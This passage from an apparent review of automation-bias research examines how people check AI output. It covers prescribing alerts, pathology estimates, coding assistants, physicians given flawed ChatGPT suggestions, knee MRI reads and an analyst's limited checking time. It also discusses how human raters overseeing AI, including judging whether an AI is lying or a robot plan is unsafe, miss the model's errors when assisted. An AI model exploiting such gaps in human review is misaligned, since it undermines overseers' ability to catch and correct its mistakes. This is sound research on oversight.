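Complex scenarios raised load without raising errors, yet the students who made errors had lower load. Both findings can hold if the load scores reflect not only how demanding a scenario was but also how much effort students put in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the students check carefully and half skim. On a ten-point scale of mental load, skimmers rate a three-drug scenario 3 and checkers rate it 5. An eight-drug scenario requires more typing and reading from everyone, so skimmers rate it 5 and checkers rate it 7. The average load rises from 4 to 6, but the number of missed errors hardly changes because the same half of the students still skim. Within each kind of scenario, the students who miss errors are mostly skimmers, who report two points less load than checkers. The example reproduces both puzzling results without anyone being overloaded.

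The records of which pages students opened partly fit this explanation. When the alerts were faulty, students looked up the unsafe drug about as often when it was one of eight drugs as when it was one of three. If that drug's page was the one that mattered, it is less surprising that errors stayed level.

But students did spend less time reading about each drug when there were more to check. They took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds over the three-drug scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds over the eight-drug ones. Those who used the reference spent about 34% of their time on it in the simple scenarios and about 20% in the complex ones. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or 18 seconds per drug against 8. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages leave out scenarios in which a student opened nothing, while the median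 times include them. Students seem to have spent a fairly fixed amount of time reading, regardless of the number of drugs.

Complexity reduced checking, which could lead to harm, but it did not detectably increase errors in this experiment. Lyell and colleagues found this puzzling. They suggest that three drugs may already have been enough to bring on the bias, so that eight made little further difference. It is also possible that students skipped checks mainly on drugs that were obviously fine, which would be a sensible way to save time.

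The analyst with the twelve-page sales report could behave the same way. If her draft grows to thirty pages, she may well spend the same half hour on it and feel that she has worked harder. Cutting it back to twelve pages would help only if she spent the saved time looking things up.

### What might explain the lower load

Lyell and colleagues favour an explanation based on effort. In their view, people are "cognitive misers" who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking, and an alert system gives them a shortcut. Low load would then be a result of low effort and would not itself cause people to follow wrong advice.

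Catching the error could also have raised the load, rather than the other way around. Besides the work of checking, a student who reads that a drug is dangerous for this patient has to decide whether the page applies, whether to believe it over the system, and what to do about the order, while a student who notices nothing moves on to the next drug. If that extra work explains the difference in load, the comparison is little evidence of how hard the two students were trying beforehand.

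Differences in knowledge could produce the same pattern. A student who doesn't know that two drugs interact will find the scenario easy. One who half remembers the interaction will notice a problem, feel more load, and be more likely to catch the error, and effort may have little to do with it. Knowledge could also explain why students who opened the right page made fewer errors. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking caused more errors, and surely it sometimes did, but a student may also open a page because something about the drug already looks wrong. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning which page each student must read.

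Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when load is low might suggest that low load itself caused the errors. If so, students should have made fewer errors in the eight-drug scenarios, which kept them busier. They did make slightly fewer, but the difference was too small to support the theory.

The result for commission errors fits the effort explanation badly. If students obeyed false alarms to save effort, they should also have had lower load, but they didn't. Lyell and colleagues only call the result curious. Perhaps an alarm makes everyone stop and think a little, including the people who then obey it.

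The data rule out the simple explanation that the students who missed errors were the ones struggling most. They don't show what would happen to a junior doctor with eight drugs to prescribe, a ringing phone and four more patients waiting. Nor do they mean that professionals who find the work easy are safe from following wrong advice, since someone who feels confident and unburdened has little reason to check it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that in Ong and colleagues' experiment with difficult eye cases, AI help lowered clinicians' sense of burden, and their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

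### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology. Nearly all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did it again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

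The study used a real AI tool, which was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias whenever a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a DNA test, and the participant then followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This happened in 19 of the 280 estimates made without the countdown and 19 of the 280 made with it.

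Time pressure therefore didn't make people switch from right to wrong more often, but it did increase the influence of the AI's number. The researchers measured influence as the distance a participant moved from their first estimate, divided by that distance plus the distance still separating them from the AI's number. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its number. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

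This change is small in practice. A pathologist who first estimates 30% and then sees an AI estimate of 50% would end up at 39.6% if she moved 0.48 of the way toward it, and at 40.8% if she moved 0.54 of the way. A difference of about one point will seldom carry anyone across a threshold, which may be why the number of switches stayed the same. With only 38 switches in total, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

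Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. In the 19 cases under time pressure, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 points in the cases without it. The estimates varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain this difference, which the researchers report descriptively, without a statistical test. The AI may also not have caused some of the changed estimates, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers. No group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens.

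Relying on the AI was also a reasonable response to time pressure. Working alone, participants were off by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 12.2 points under the countdown, which is better than they did alone without it. People who have to rush their own estimates have good reason to give more weight to a second opinion, but participants also gave weight to the AI when it was badly wrong.

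Other studies of time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support for emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time.

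The timing of the advice may explain part of the disagreement. If a person has already decided when the advice arrives, ignoring it is quickest, so a deadline makes them more likely to ignore both good and bad advice. If the advice is there from the start, accepting it is quickest. Rosbach's participants were closer to the second situation, because they saw the AI's figure while making a new estimate, although they had given their own estimates two weeks earlier. The analyst is also in the second situation, because the tool completes her draft before she has formed any opinion. This explanation fits only a handful of studies, but it suggests that deadlines are more dangerous with tools that produce finished work than with tools that comment on a person's own work.

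*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how much was at stake instead of how much time people had. Participants with more at stake deliberated for longer, yet they tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong. Having more time doesn't ensure that people verify a recommendation, because they can spend that time just growing more comfortable with it.

*Offloading Score* (2026) reports a comparable experiment in programming, with much longer deadlines. Participants built small web applications with any AI tools they liked; 20 had one hour and 20 had four. The researchers wanted to validate a new measure of how much people rely on AI. They reasoned that time pressure is already known to increase reliance, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That is a fair way to test a measure, but the study is weak evidence about time pressure because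 its design assumes the effect. The researchers call the existing evidence for the effect robust and include work by Rosbach's group in it, but Rosbach and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. A high score also would not show that anyone had accepted faulty code, since a programmer with only an hour may be right to rely heavily on a tool.

### Load from hard decisions

The clearest support for the common claim comes from *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that recorded brain activity. The 34 participants saw noisy pictures of everyday things such as boats and dogs, and had six seconds to choose among four labels. They then saw the picture again with the AI's choice marked and decided a second time. The AI labeled 80% of the pictures correctly at every level of difficulty.

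The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical signals at the scalp, which avoids the problems of self-reporting. When workload was low, participants relied on the AI appropriately, and the two together did better than either alone. When workload was high, participants accepted many more wrong labels and this advantage disappeared. Heatmaps showing which parts of the picture influenced the AI made no significant difference in either case.

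This seems to be the opposite of the prescribing result, but the load had a different source. Zhang and colleagues made the pictures ambiguous, so that more than one answer seemed plausible, instead of giving people extra work. High workload was a sign that a participant found a picture hard to identify. That participant would probably have relied on the AI because they didn't know the answer, even if nothing was taxing their memory or attention.

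Some of the over-reliance may have been good judgement. A person who cannot make out the picture and guesses at random among four labels will be right a quarter of the time. If they switch from a lucky guess to a wrong AI label, the usual measures count this as over-reliance. But if the AI is right four times in five, that person should nearly always take its advice.

The medical students could look up the answer, but most of those with faulty alerts never opened the page. Because Zhang's participants had no way to look up the answer, a lighter workload, with fewer pictures or longer breaks, might have done little to improve their decisions on the hardest pictures. They needed clearer pictures or independent evidence about what the pictures showed.

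Zhang and colleagues cite Parkes's finding that people rely on decision aids more when a task *feels* difficult, whatever its objective complexity. This may partly explain why five extra drugs changed so little. A longer list takes more work, but each drug can look as straightforward as before, and a student who sees no difficulty has no particular reason to rely on the system or to doubt it. An AI-written report can have the same effect on the analyst, because fluent prose is easy to read even when checking it would take a lot of work.

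## What AI-generated work adds to a professional's load

Experimenters have raised people's load with interruptions, countdowns, noisy pictures and longer lists of drugs. In an office that uses generative AI, some of the load comes from the AI's output. An analyst who has AI write a twelve-page report on regional sales still has to check whether it is right. Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this the verification burden in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article for The Conversation. She defines it as the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is accurate and appropriate, and cites a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems for the term.

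The time a check takes doesn't always match the mental effort it requires. Tracing forty figures to a spreadsheet may take most of an hour without straining working memory, while deciding whether a short legal argument is sound may take ten very hard minutes. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI in knowledge work, includes both time and mental effort in verification burden, along with the work of coordinating the checks. A professional who reports a heavy burden may therefore be short of time without being cognitively overloaded.

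### Checking work that someone didn't write

In an early paper on the problem, *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument about process plants to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They gave four reasons why these tools sometimes take more time than they save. The tools shift people from producing work to evaluating it, add chores such as writing prompts and adapting the output, and interrupt people with suggestions. Automation also tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

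The switch from producing work to evaluating it most affects how well people catch errors, because people learn about a piece of work by making it. Simkute and colleagues quote a programmer who didn't spot an error at first and thought they would have understood the code better if they had written it. In another study they describe, programmers could not use their intuition about where a bug might be, and ended up reworking the AI's code or abandoning it. Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. If the analyst had typed the 4% into a table herself, she might well have noticed when 14% appeared three pages later.

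People who write something also check it as they go. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of creativity in programming, found that people checked their code often and briefly when they worked without an AI, but less often and for longer when they used one. Of the 16 participants who left the coding to the AI, 11 spent the checking stage examining the code by hand, partly to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind. A long check at the end presumably puts more load on working memory than a series of short ones, since each short check covers only a few lines that the programmer has just written.

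Someone monitoring a gauge knows where to look and what reading is normal, but any sentence in an AI-generated draft may be wrong, and the draft may also leave out something it should include. As Feigh points out, a worker can't tell in advance whether anything is wrong, let alone where or how, so it is hard to know when to stop checking. An analyst can tell when a report she is writing is finished, but when she has found three errors in one she is checking, she may have found them all or there may be many more.

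Analysts can often see which parts of a weak human draft need checking, because a junior colleague who doesn't understand the warehouse lease, for example, will probably write something vague about it. AI prose reads equally well whether it is right or wrong, and Feigh cites research showing that people find text more credible when it is easy to read. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues similarly that readers can't judge a scientific paper's reliability by inspecting its surface. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people building software with AI, one participant described skipping a careful review because the AI's summary of its work sounded so confident.

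The length of an output is also a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that a brief answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

People can at least check AI-written code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' accounts of how they checked such code. In 53% of them the researcher ran the code to see whether it worked, in 19% they read it, and in 3% they used a suite of tests. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but not all faults cause a crash. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* lists several that remained in programs that worked when demonstrated, including out-of-date packages and a fix that silently turned off checks on user input. Only participants who had set aside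 time to read the code caught them.

Checking is also discouraging work. Feigh observes that writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. If the checker does find an error, they have to correct it and check again. She cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if the fix took more work. This gives a busy person some reason not to look very hard for mistakes.

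### How far the older experiments apply

These differences make it uncertain how far the findings from experiments with gauges and radar displays apply to AI drafts. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, use a standard model that divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and specifying an action. Generative AI automates all four at once, for untrained users, on almost any subject. Pak and colleagues argue that researchers established the classic effects of automation only in trained operators working in bounded domains. They call it an open question whether those effects persist, grow stronger or change when none of these conditions hold.

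Many of the "trained operators" were students, but they had learned what to look for in one simulated system. The analyst may ask one tool about sales, leases and tax law in a single afternoon, and can recognise a bad answer on perhaps two of them. But most professionals aren't untrained in the sense Pak and colleagues mean. A lawyer, for example, knows the law even if nobody has taught her to supervise an AI tool that writes about it.

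### What workers report

Most of the evidence on how much load AI adds at work is self-reported. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when they used generative AI. According to Feigh, respondents described shifting from producing material to verifying it. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that those with more confidence in the AI said they put less effort into critical thinking. This measures self-reported effort rather than cognitive load, and the survey can't show whether confident people were careless or had good tools and easy tasks. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that respondents also named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically.

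Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The two figures are compatible because the same person may check AI output on some occasions and not on others, but neither figure measures how much checking people do.

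*Generative artificial intelligence and terminology work* (Li, Li and Lu, 2026) is the largest survey that measured load directly. Its 1,760 respondents work with specialist terms, and include translators and terminologists. They rated their load on the NASA-TLX and reported how readily they used seven prompting strategies, such as giving the model examples or listing what it must not do. Those who used more of these strategies reported lower load, and the relationship was similar for novices and experts. Li and colleagues suggest that a careful prompt avoids later rounds of correction.

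That is plausible, but the survey took place at a single time, so the reverse could also be true. People who find the work easy may have more energy for careful prompts. Li and colleagues also averaged all six NASA-TLX ratings, so their scores mix load with effort. Every respondent already used AI, so the survey can't show whether AI raised or lowered anyone's load. A low score isn't necessarily good, since the medical students who missed prescribing errors also reported lower load than the others.

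In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people completed both questionnaires. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Participants had moved towards directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. They consistently felt more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their cognitive load and their ability to concentrate without interruption. They rated each of these on a five-point scale. Only current users of AI assistants could answer, so the results exclude engineers who had given up on the tools in the meantime and may be too favourable.

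In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). These developers used coding agents, which write code and also take actions such as running commands. Most said that agents had lightened their workload, yet many found supervising them mentally demanding. Even among those who reviewed most or all of the code with care, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without looking at it closely. Again, all of this is self-report from people who chose to answer. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. (One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", so its sender had probably not verified the output.)

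Interviews help explain why the work feels heavy. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI. The interviewees described a heavier mental load and workload, and anxiety about being accountable for the results. Alami and colleagues say verification is demanding because people have to rebuild enough understanding of the code to answer for it. But the company was also pushing staff to use AI, with designated "AI ambassadors" and a maturity model for assessing their own use, so some of the strain may have come from that pressure rather than from checking.

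*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) describes how AI can also add to engineers' load by giving them more options to evaluate. An engineer who asks for a moderately complex feature may receive several versions, optional settings and extra helper functions. Even if all of them are sound, the engineer has to decide which ones fit the existing system. The account draws on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

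Some employees experience cognitive fatigue and information overload when they supervise AI systems, which a 2026 study by the Boston Consulting Group called "AI brain fry" (Sandle, 2026). This fatigue matters for the employees' own sake, but it is weaker evidence that they make errors, because someone can be exhausted after checking everything properly.

People can also be quite wrong about how AI affects their work. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer when they used AI but estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The trial was small, and coding tools have improved considerably since, so the 19% figure is probably a poor guide to current tools. The trial is still a good reason not to treat workers' impressions as measurements. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on the oversight of coding agents, cites research in which developers struggled to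 tell correct AI output from incorrect output but remained confident in their judgement, so someone who finds checking easy may be missing the difficult parts.

A small amount of evidence doesn't depend on how people feel. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. In that study, Copilot offered short pieces of code while the programmers were still writing the program. The share could be larger with an agent that delivers a finished program, or smaller if people give up on reading it.

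### Where AI makes work easier

Other studies, including some of the same profession, describe AI as reducing load. Alami and colleagues cite a field study in which developers valued generative AI for monotonous, repetitive and structured tasks, and felt that it improved their workload. Vella and Blincoe cite research in which load fell because programmers could find information without leaving their editor. They also cite research in which load rose when the task was complex or the AI gave wordy suggestions that didn't account for the rest of the project.

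Those who find that AI tools reduce load and those who find that they add to it are mostly describing different tasks. Load falls when the work is routine and the person can quickly recognise a good result, or when the tool saves them a search. It rises when the output is long, has to fit into something larger, or concerns a subject the person doesn't know well. Simkute and colleagues predicted much the same pattern when they wrote that automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

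Automatic tests can also do part of the checking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* treats verification as a lighter burden in software engineering for this reason. That seems too optimistic about what people do, since few of the scientific programmers used a test suite, though professional engineers probably use them more. Mathematics is a clearer example. Celik and Al-Hashimi discuss a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI's agents produced in 2026. A computer can check that such a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but this is far less work than checking every step.

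The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey can have a lighter workload and still find supervision demanding because AI can reduce routine work while adding review work. In a hypothetical example, a developer without AI spends six hours on routine coding and two on hard design decisions. An agent cuts the routine coding to one hour but adds an hour of demanding review. The same work now takes her four hours instead of eight, but three of those four hours are demanding, compared with two of the eight before.

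The effect on her day depends on her employer. If she goes home early or spends the afternoon on something undemanding, she has one more hour of demanding work than before but four fewer hours at work. If her employer doubles her assignments to fill the day, she does two hours of routine work and six of demanding work. The load of each assignment has hardly changed, but the demanding part of her day has tripled. Professionals could therefore easily report that AI helps when surveyed about a task, yet report being worn out when surveyed about the whole day. To measure the effect on errors, researchers would have to record how much work people were given as well as whether they had the tool.

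### A day's worth of checks

However a person feels about checking, there is only so much time for it. Suppose that a proper check of one of the analyst's drafts takes 12 minutes. Ten drafts take two hours. Forty take 480 minutes, which is her whole eight-hour day, with nothing left for clients, lunch or correcting what she finds. If the firm allows her two hours a day for checking, she can do the following:

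| Drafts a day | Time to check all of them properly | Minutes for each if she has two hours | Share she can check properly in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 12 | 100% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 6 | 50% |
| 40 | 8 hours | 3 | 25% |

A faster AI doesn't help with this. Even if she spends the whole day checking, she can approve at most 40 drafts, whether the tool writes each one in ten minutes or ten seconds. The true limit is lower because some drafts need correcting. If one draft in five takes another 30 minutes to correct and recheck, the average rises to 18 minutes per draft and she can finish only 26 in a day.

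When a professional has more drafts than she has time to check fully, she must either shorten the checks or check only a sample. Suppose a full check finds 60% of errors. If she fully checks a random quarter of the drafts, she finds 15% of all the errors (a quarter of 60%). Spending three minutes on every draft is better only if a three-minute check finds more than 15% of errors.

Whether it is better to check every draft briefly or a few drafts fully depends on the errors. In three minutes, the analyst can open the spreadsheet and compare the main growth figures, so short checks would probably find most mistakes like the 14% figure. To find the missing lease, she has to compare the draft with all her notes, and three minutes of that might find almost nothing. A few full checks are likely to catch more omissions than many short ones, even though they leave three-quarters of the drafts unchecked.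 A sensible analyst might compare the main figures in every draft and read a few drafts against the notes.

Sampling also lets everyone see what was left out. The firm knows that she didn't check 30 of the 40 drafts and can decide whether that is acceptable. If she instead spends three minutes on each draft, all 40 go out as "checked", even though each has had only a quarter of the work that a check used to involve.

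People seem to shorten their checks without anyone deciding they should. The medical students spent less time reading about each drug when they had more to prescribe. Simkute and colleagues describe stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow these in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more of what was happening. Programmers with many AI suggestions to choose from similarly scanned them for certain keywords and structures.

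A tool can save reviewers time by indicating which outputs need attention. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, estimates how much output a reviewer must check to keep errors within a set tolerance. When the tool gave no sign of its confidence, the reviewer had to check everything because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%. At that rate, the analyst would have to check about 20 of her 40 drafts, which would take just under four hours, still twice the time she has. The saving also isn't guaranteed, since errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of the 20 configurations tested.

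The same paper warns that estimating the burden with hindsight understates it, by a factor of about 2.7 in the paper's figures. Reviewers don't know in advance which outputs will need them, but a manager looking back can see which ones did and conclude that checking only those would have been enough.

Handing the checks to another machine would spare the analyst's attention, but checking would still take more resources than writing. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating misleading articles with the estimated cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. With the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. The gap exists even when no person does the checking, because checking an article requires finding evidence, while a plausible article can be generated without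 any.

When people skip checks, someone else often has to do them. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes how "workslop", AI output that looks professional but is of uncertain quality, pushes checking onto other people. In a study it cites, 40% of workslop passed between peers and 18% went from staff to their managers. These shares don't measure how much extra checking workslop causes, but it can easily take longer than the time the first person saved. Suppose the analyst saves 12 minutes by not checking a report that goes to five people. Each of them will probably assume she has checked it, but if they all check it themselves, the firm and its client spend an hour in total.

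Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding work verification debt. In their account, the debt begins when someone bases another claim or decision on an unchecked draft, and it grows as more work depends on that draft. A draft that everyone treats as provisional creates no debt. The analyst could correct the 14% on Friday by changing one number, but by spring the client may have hired staff and ordered stock for the north because of it.

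Employers can mistake this kind of borrowing for efficiency. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang (2026) worry that expert reviewers will resign and firms will replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI output more and approve it faster. A manager who counts approvals per hour would see an improvement. Tate and Yang argue that organisations have to budget for oversight. In the analyst's case, the firm would have to pay for eight hours of checking if it wants 40 properly checked drafts, or ask her for fewer.

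## How often people catch AI errors in professional tasks

The 60% catch rate in the analyst's examples is invented. In experiments where researchers knew which questions the AI got wrong, people using the AI answered from about a fifth to about two-thirds of those questions correctly. They usually did better on the same kinds of questions without the AI. Using the AI can still raise overall accuracy, because it is right more often than it is wrong.

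### How an average hides missed errors

The largest set of figures comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They studied judgements people make when overseeing AI systems, such as whether a robot's plan is dangerous, an AI is lying or a factual answer is correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, and usually counted the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

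Some raters had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and with the model's top choice unmarked. In the remaining condition, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, suggested answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

People answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers, and 64.5% with the smaller questions. Judging by these averages, AI help made very little difference.

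The change in people's accuracy depended on whether the model, working alone, got the question right. On questions the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two conditional figures. If *r* is the share of questions that the model gets right, then:

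overall accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. For every 1,000 questions, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 653 questions Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| Right answers on the 347 questions Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
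| Right answers in total | 625 | 617 |

Raters with the candidate answers gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, a net drop of only eight. With Gemini's smaller questions, the gain was about 73 and the loss about 53, and the average went up.

The second row of the table matters most to anyone who employs people to catch an AI's mistakes. A rater who copied Sonnet's answer every time would have scored 65.3%, higher than the raters scored with its help, but would have corrected none of its mistakes, like the earlier reviewer who approved every output.

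Some of the missed errors could hurt somebody. When raters judged detailed robot plans, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, but only 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. They got better at recognising safe plans when they had help.

Showing people alternative answers usually did not keep them from choosing a wrong one. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the answer the model ranked first was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right. Among raters who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one in a set of questions about lying, and 16% in a set about which of two replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random among three candidates would have been right a third of the time. Raters couldn't see which answer the model ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Either the model's rationale for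 the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people also find that answer tempting.

The smaller questions were supposed to draw on what people knew and the model didn't. But Gemini filled in 96% of the questions in a set about different cultures, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to answer. As a result, raters mostly reviewed finished work instead of contributing their own knowledge.

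Shi and colleagues also tried to find a rule for deciding whose answer to use. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted raters would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence signals and human-model pairings. The best rule for each scored, on average, 0.3 points below always using the source that was better overall. The raters knew things that the model did not, but neither their confidence nor the model's reliably showed when to use their answer.

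### What the raters' results can support

The raters were online workers recruited through the platform Prolific and paid $15 for a session of about an hour. They had no client or patient to answer to. Because the fee was flat, a rater who checked carefully would earn less per hour than one who skimmed.

Shi and colleagues do not claim that AI help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may already have differed. But in both assisted conditions, accuracy rose on one kind of question and fell on the other. This would be expected if the help made people more likely to give the model's answers, whereas a weaker group of raters would probably have done worse on both kinds.

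The comparison is also imprecise because the researchers sorted the questions by answers the model gave separately, not by the advice each rater saw. On two sets, nearly 40% of the questions in total, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it advised the raters. Accuracy on one of these sets, which contains factual questions, fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Some of that drop could be due to poor advice on questions that the model answered correctly when it could search.

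Accuracy on these questions is also not quite the same as a catch rate. A rater may see that the model's answer is wrong and then choose a different wrong answer. That counts as a failure here, even though the rater caught the error. The two measures agree when a question has only two possible answers.

Shi and colleagues report that a bug in an early version of their software produced most of the apparent benefit of AI help on the cultural questions, until they fixed it. The software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on these questions because people had typed their answers in the wrong format. It discarded only 0.08% of those from raters working through the smaller questions, whose screen kept answers in the right format.

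The error rate is unrealistically high for many jobs. The researchers chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, since people can't add much to a model that is nearly always right. A lawyer or accountant whose tool was wrong a third of the time would probably notice and stop using it. If the complacency experiments are a guide, people check a better tool less, so these figures may overstate how often they catch errors from a tool that seldom makes them. But professionals know more about their own work than the raters knew about these questions, so they may catch more.

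### Physicians with flawed suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the suggestions contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

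Three other physicians scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning without knowing the participant's group. The average score was 84.9% with sound suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because half of the second group's cases came with sound suggestions. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did overall, it named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors (or about 54%, using the adjusted difference). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could mislead only those participants, so the drop was presumably steeper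 among them.

But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. A physician who recognized a flawed suggestion still had to work out the case alone, while a physician in the other group had the right answer on the screen. Part of the gap therefore comes from the help that good advice gave, and the trial can't show how large that part is. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the twenty hours of training helped. The training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice.

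### Clinicians reading knee scans

An experiment with knee scans shows what clinicians could do on their own. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order.

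With the AI, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and mistakes fell from roughly 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of the 290, the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. Wang and colleagues count these mistakes, 45.5% of the 290, as automation bias. That percentage is high partly because using the AI eliminated so many other mistakes.

The count of 132 probably overstates the harm, too. In about 64 readings, the clinician had been wrong alone but was right with a wrong AI diagnosis on the screen. The wrong advice is very unlikely to have helped, so these changes mostly reflect that people sometimes give different answers when they reread a scan. Some of the 132 changes from right to wrong must have happened for the same reason. The net effect of wrong advice was about 70 fewer right answers.

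Their results can be split the same way as the online raters'. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures, and those for the knee scans compare each clinician's two readings.

| | Share AI got right | AI right: people alone | AI right: people with help | AI wrong: people alone | AI wrong: people with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 65% | 76% | 84% | 37% | 21% |
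| Shi and colleagues, smaller questions | 63% | 78% | 89% | 36% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, knee scans | 91% | 88% | 99% | 77% | 67% |

In all three rows, people did better with help when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The clinicians gained a lot overall because their AI was right ten times as often as it was wrong. At the rates in the table, help from the knee AI would raise accuracy if it were right on more than about 47% of scans. For Sonnet's candidate answers, the break-even point is about 69%, slightly above its actual 65%, so the average fell a little. These break-even points assume people's habits stay the same as the tool changes, which is doubtful.

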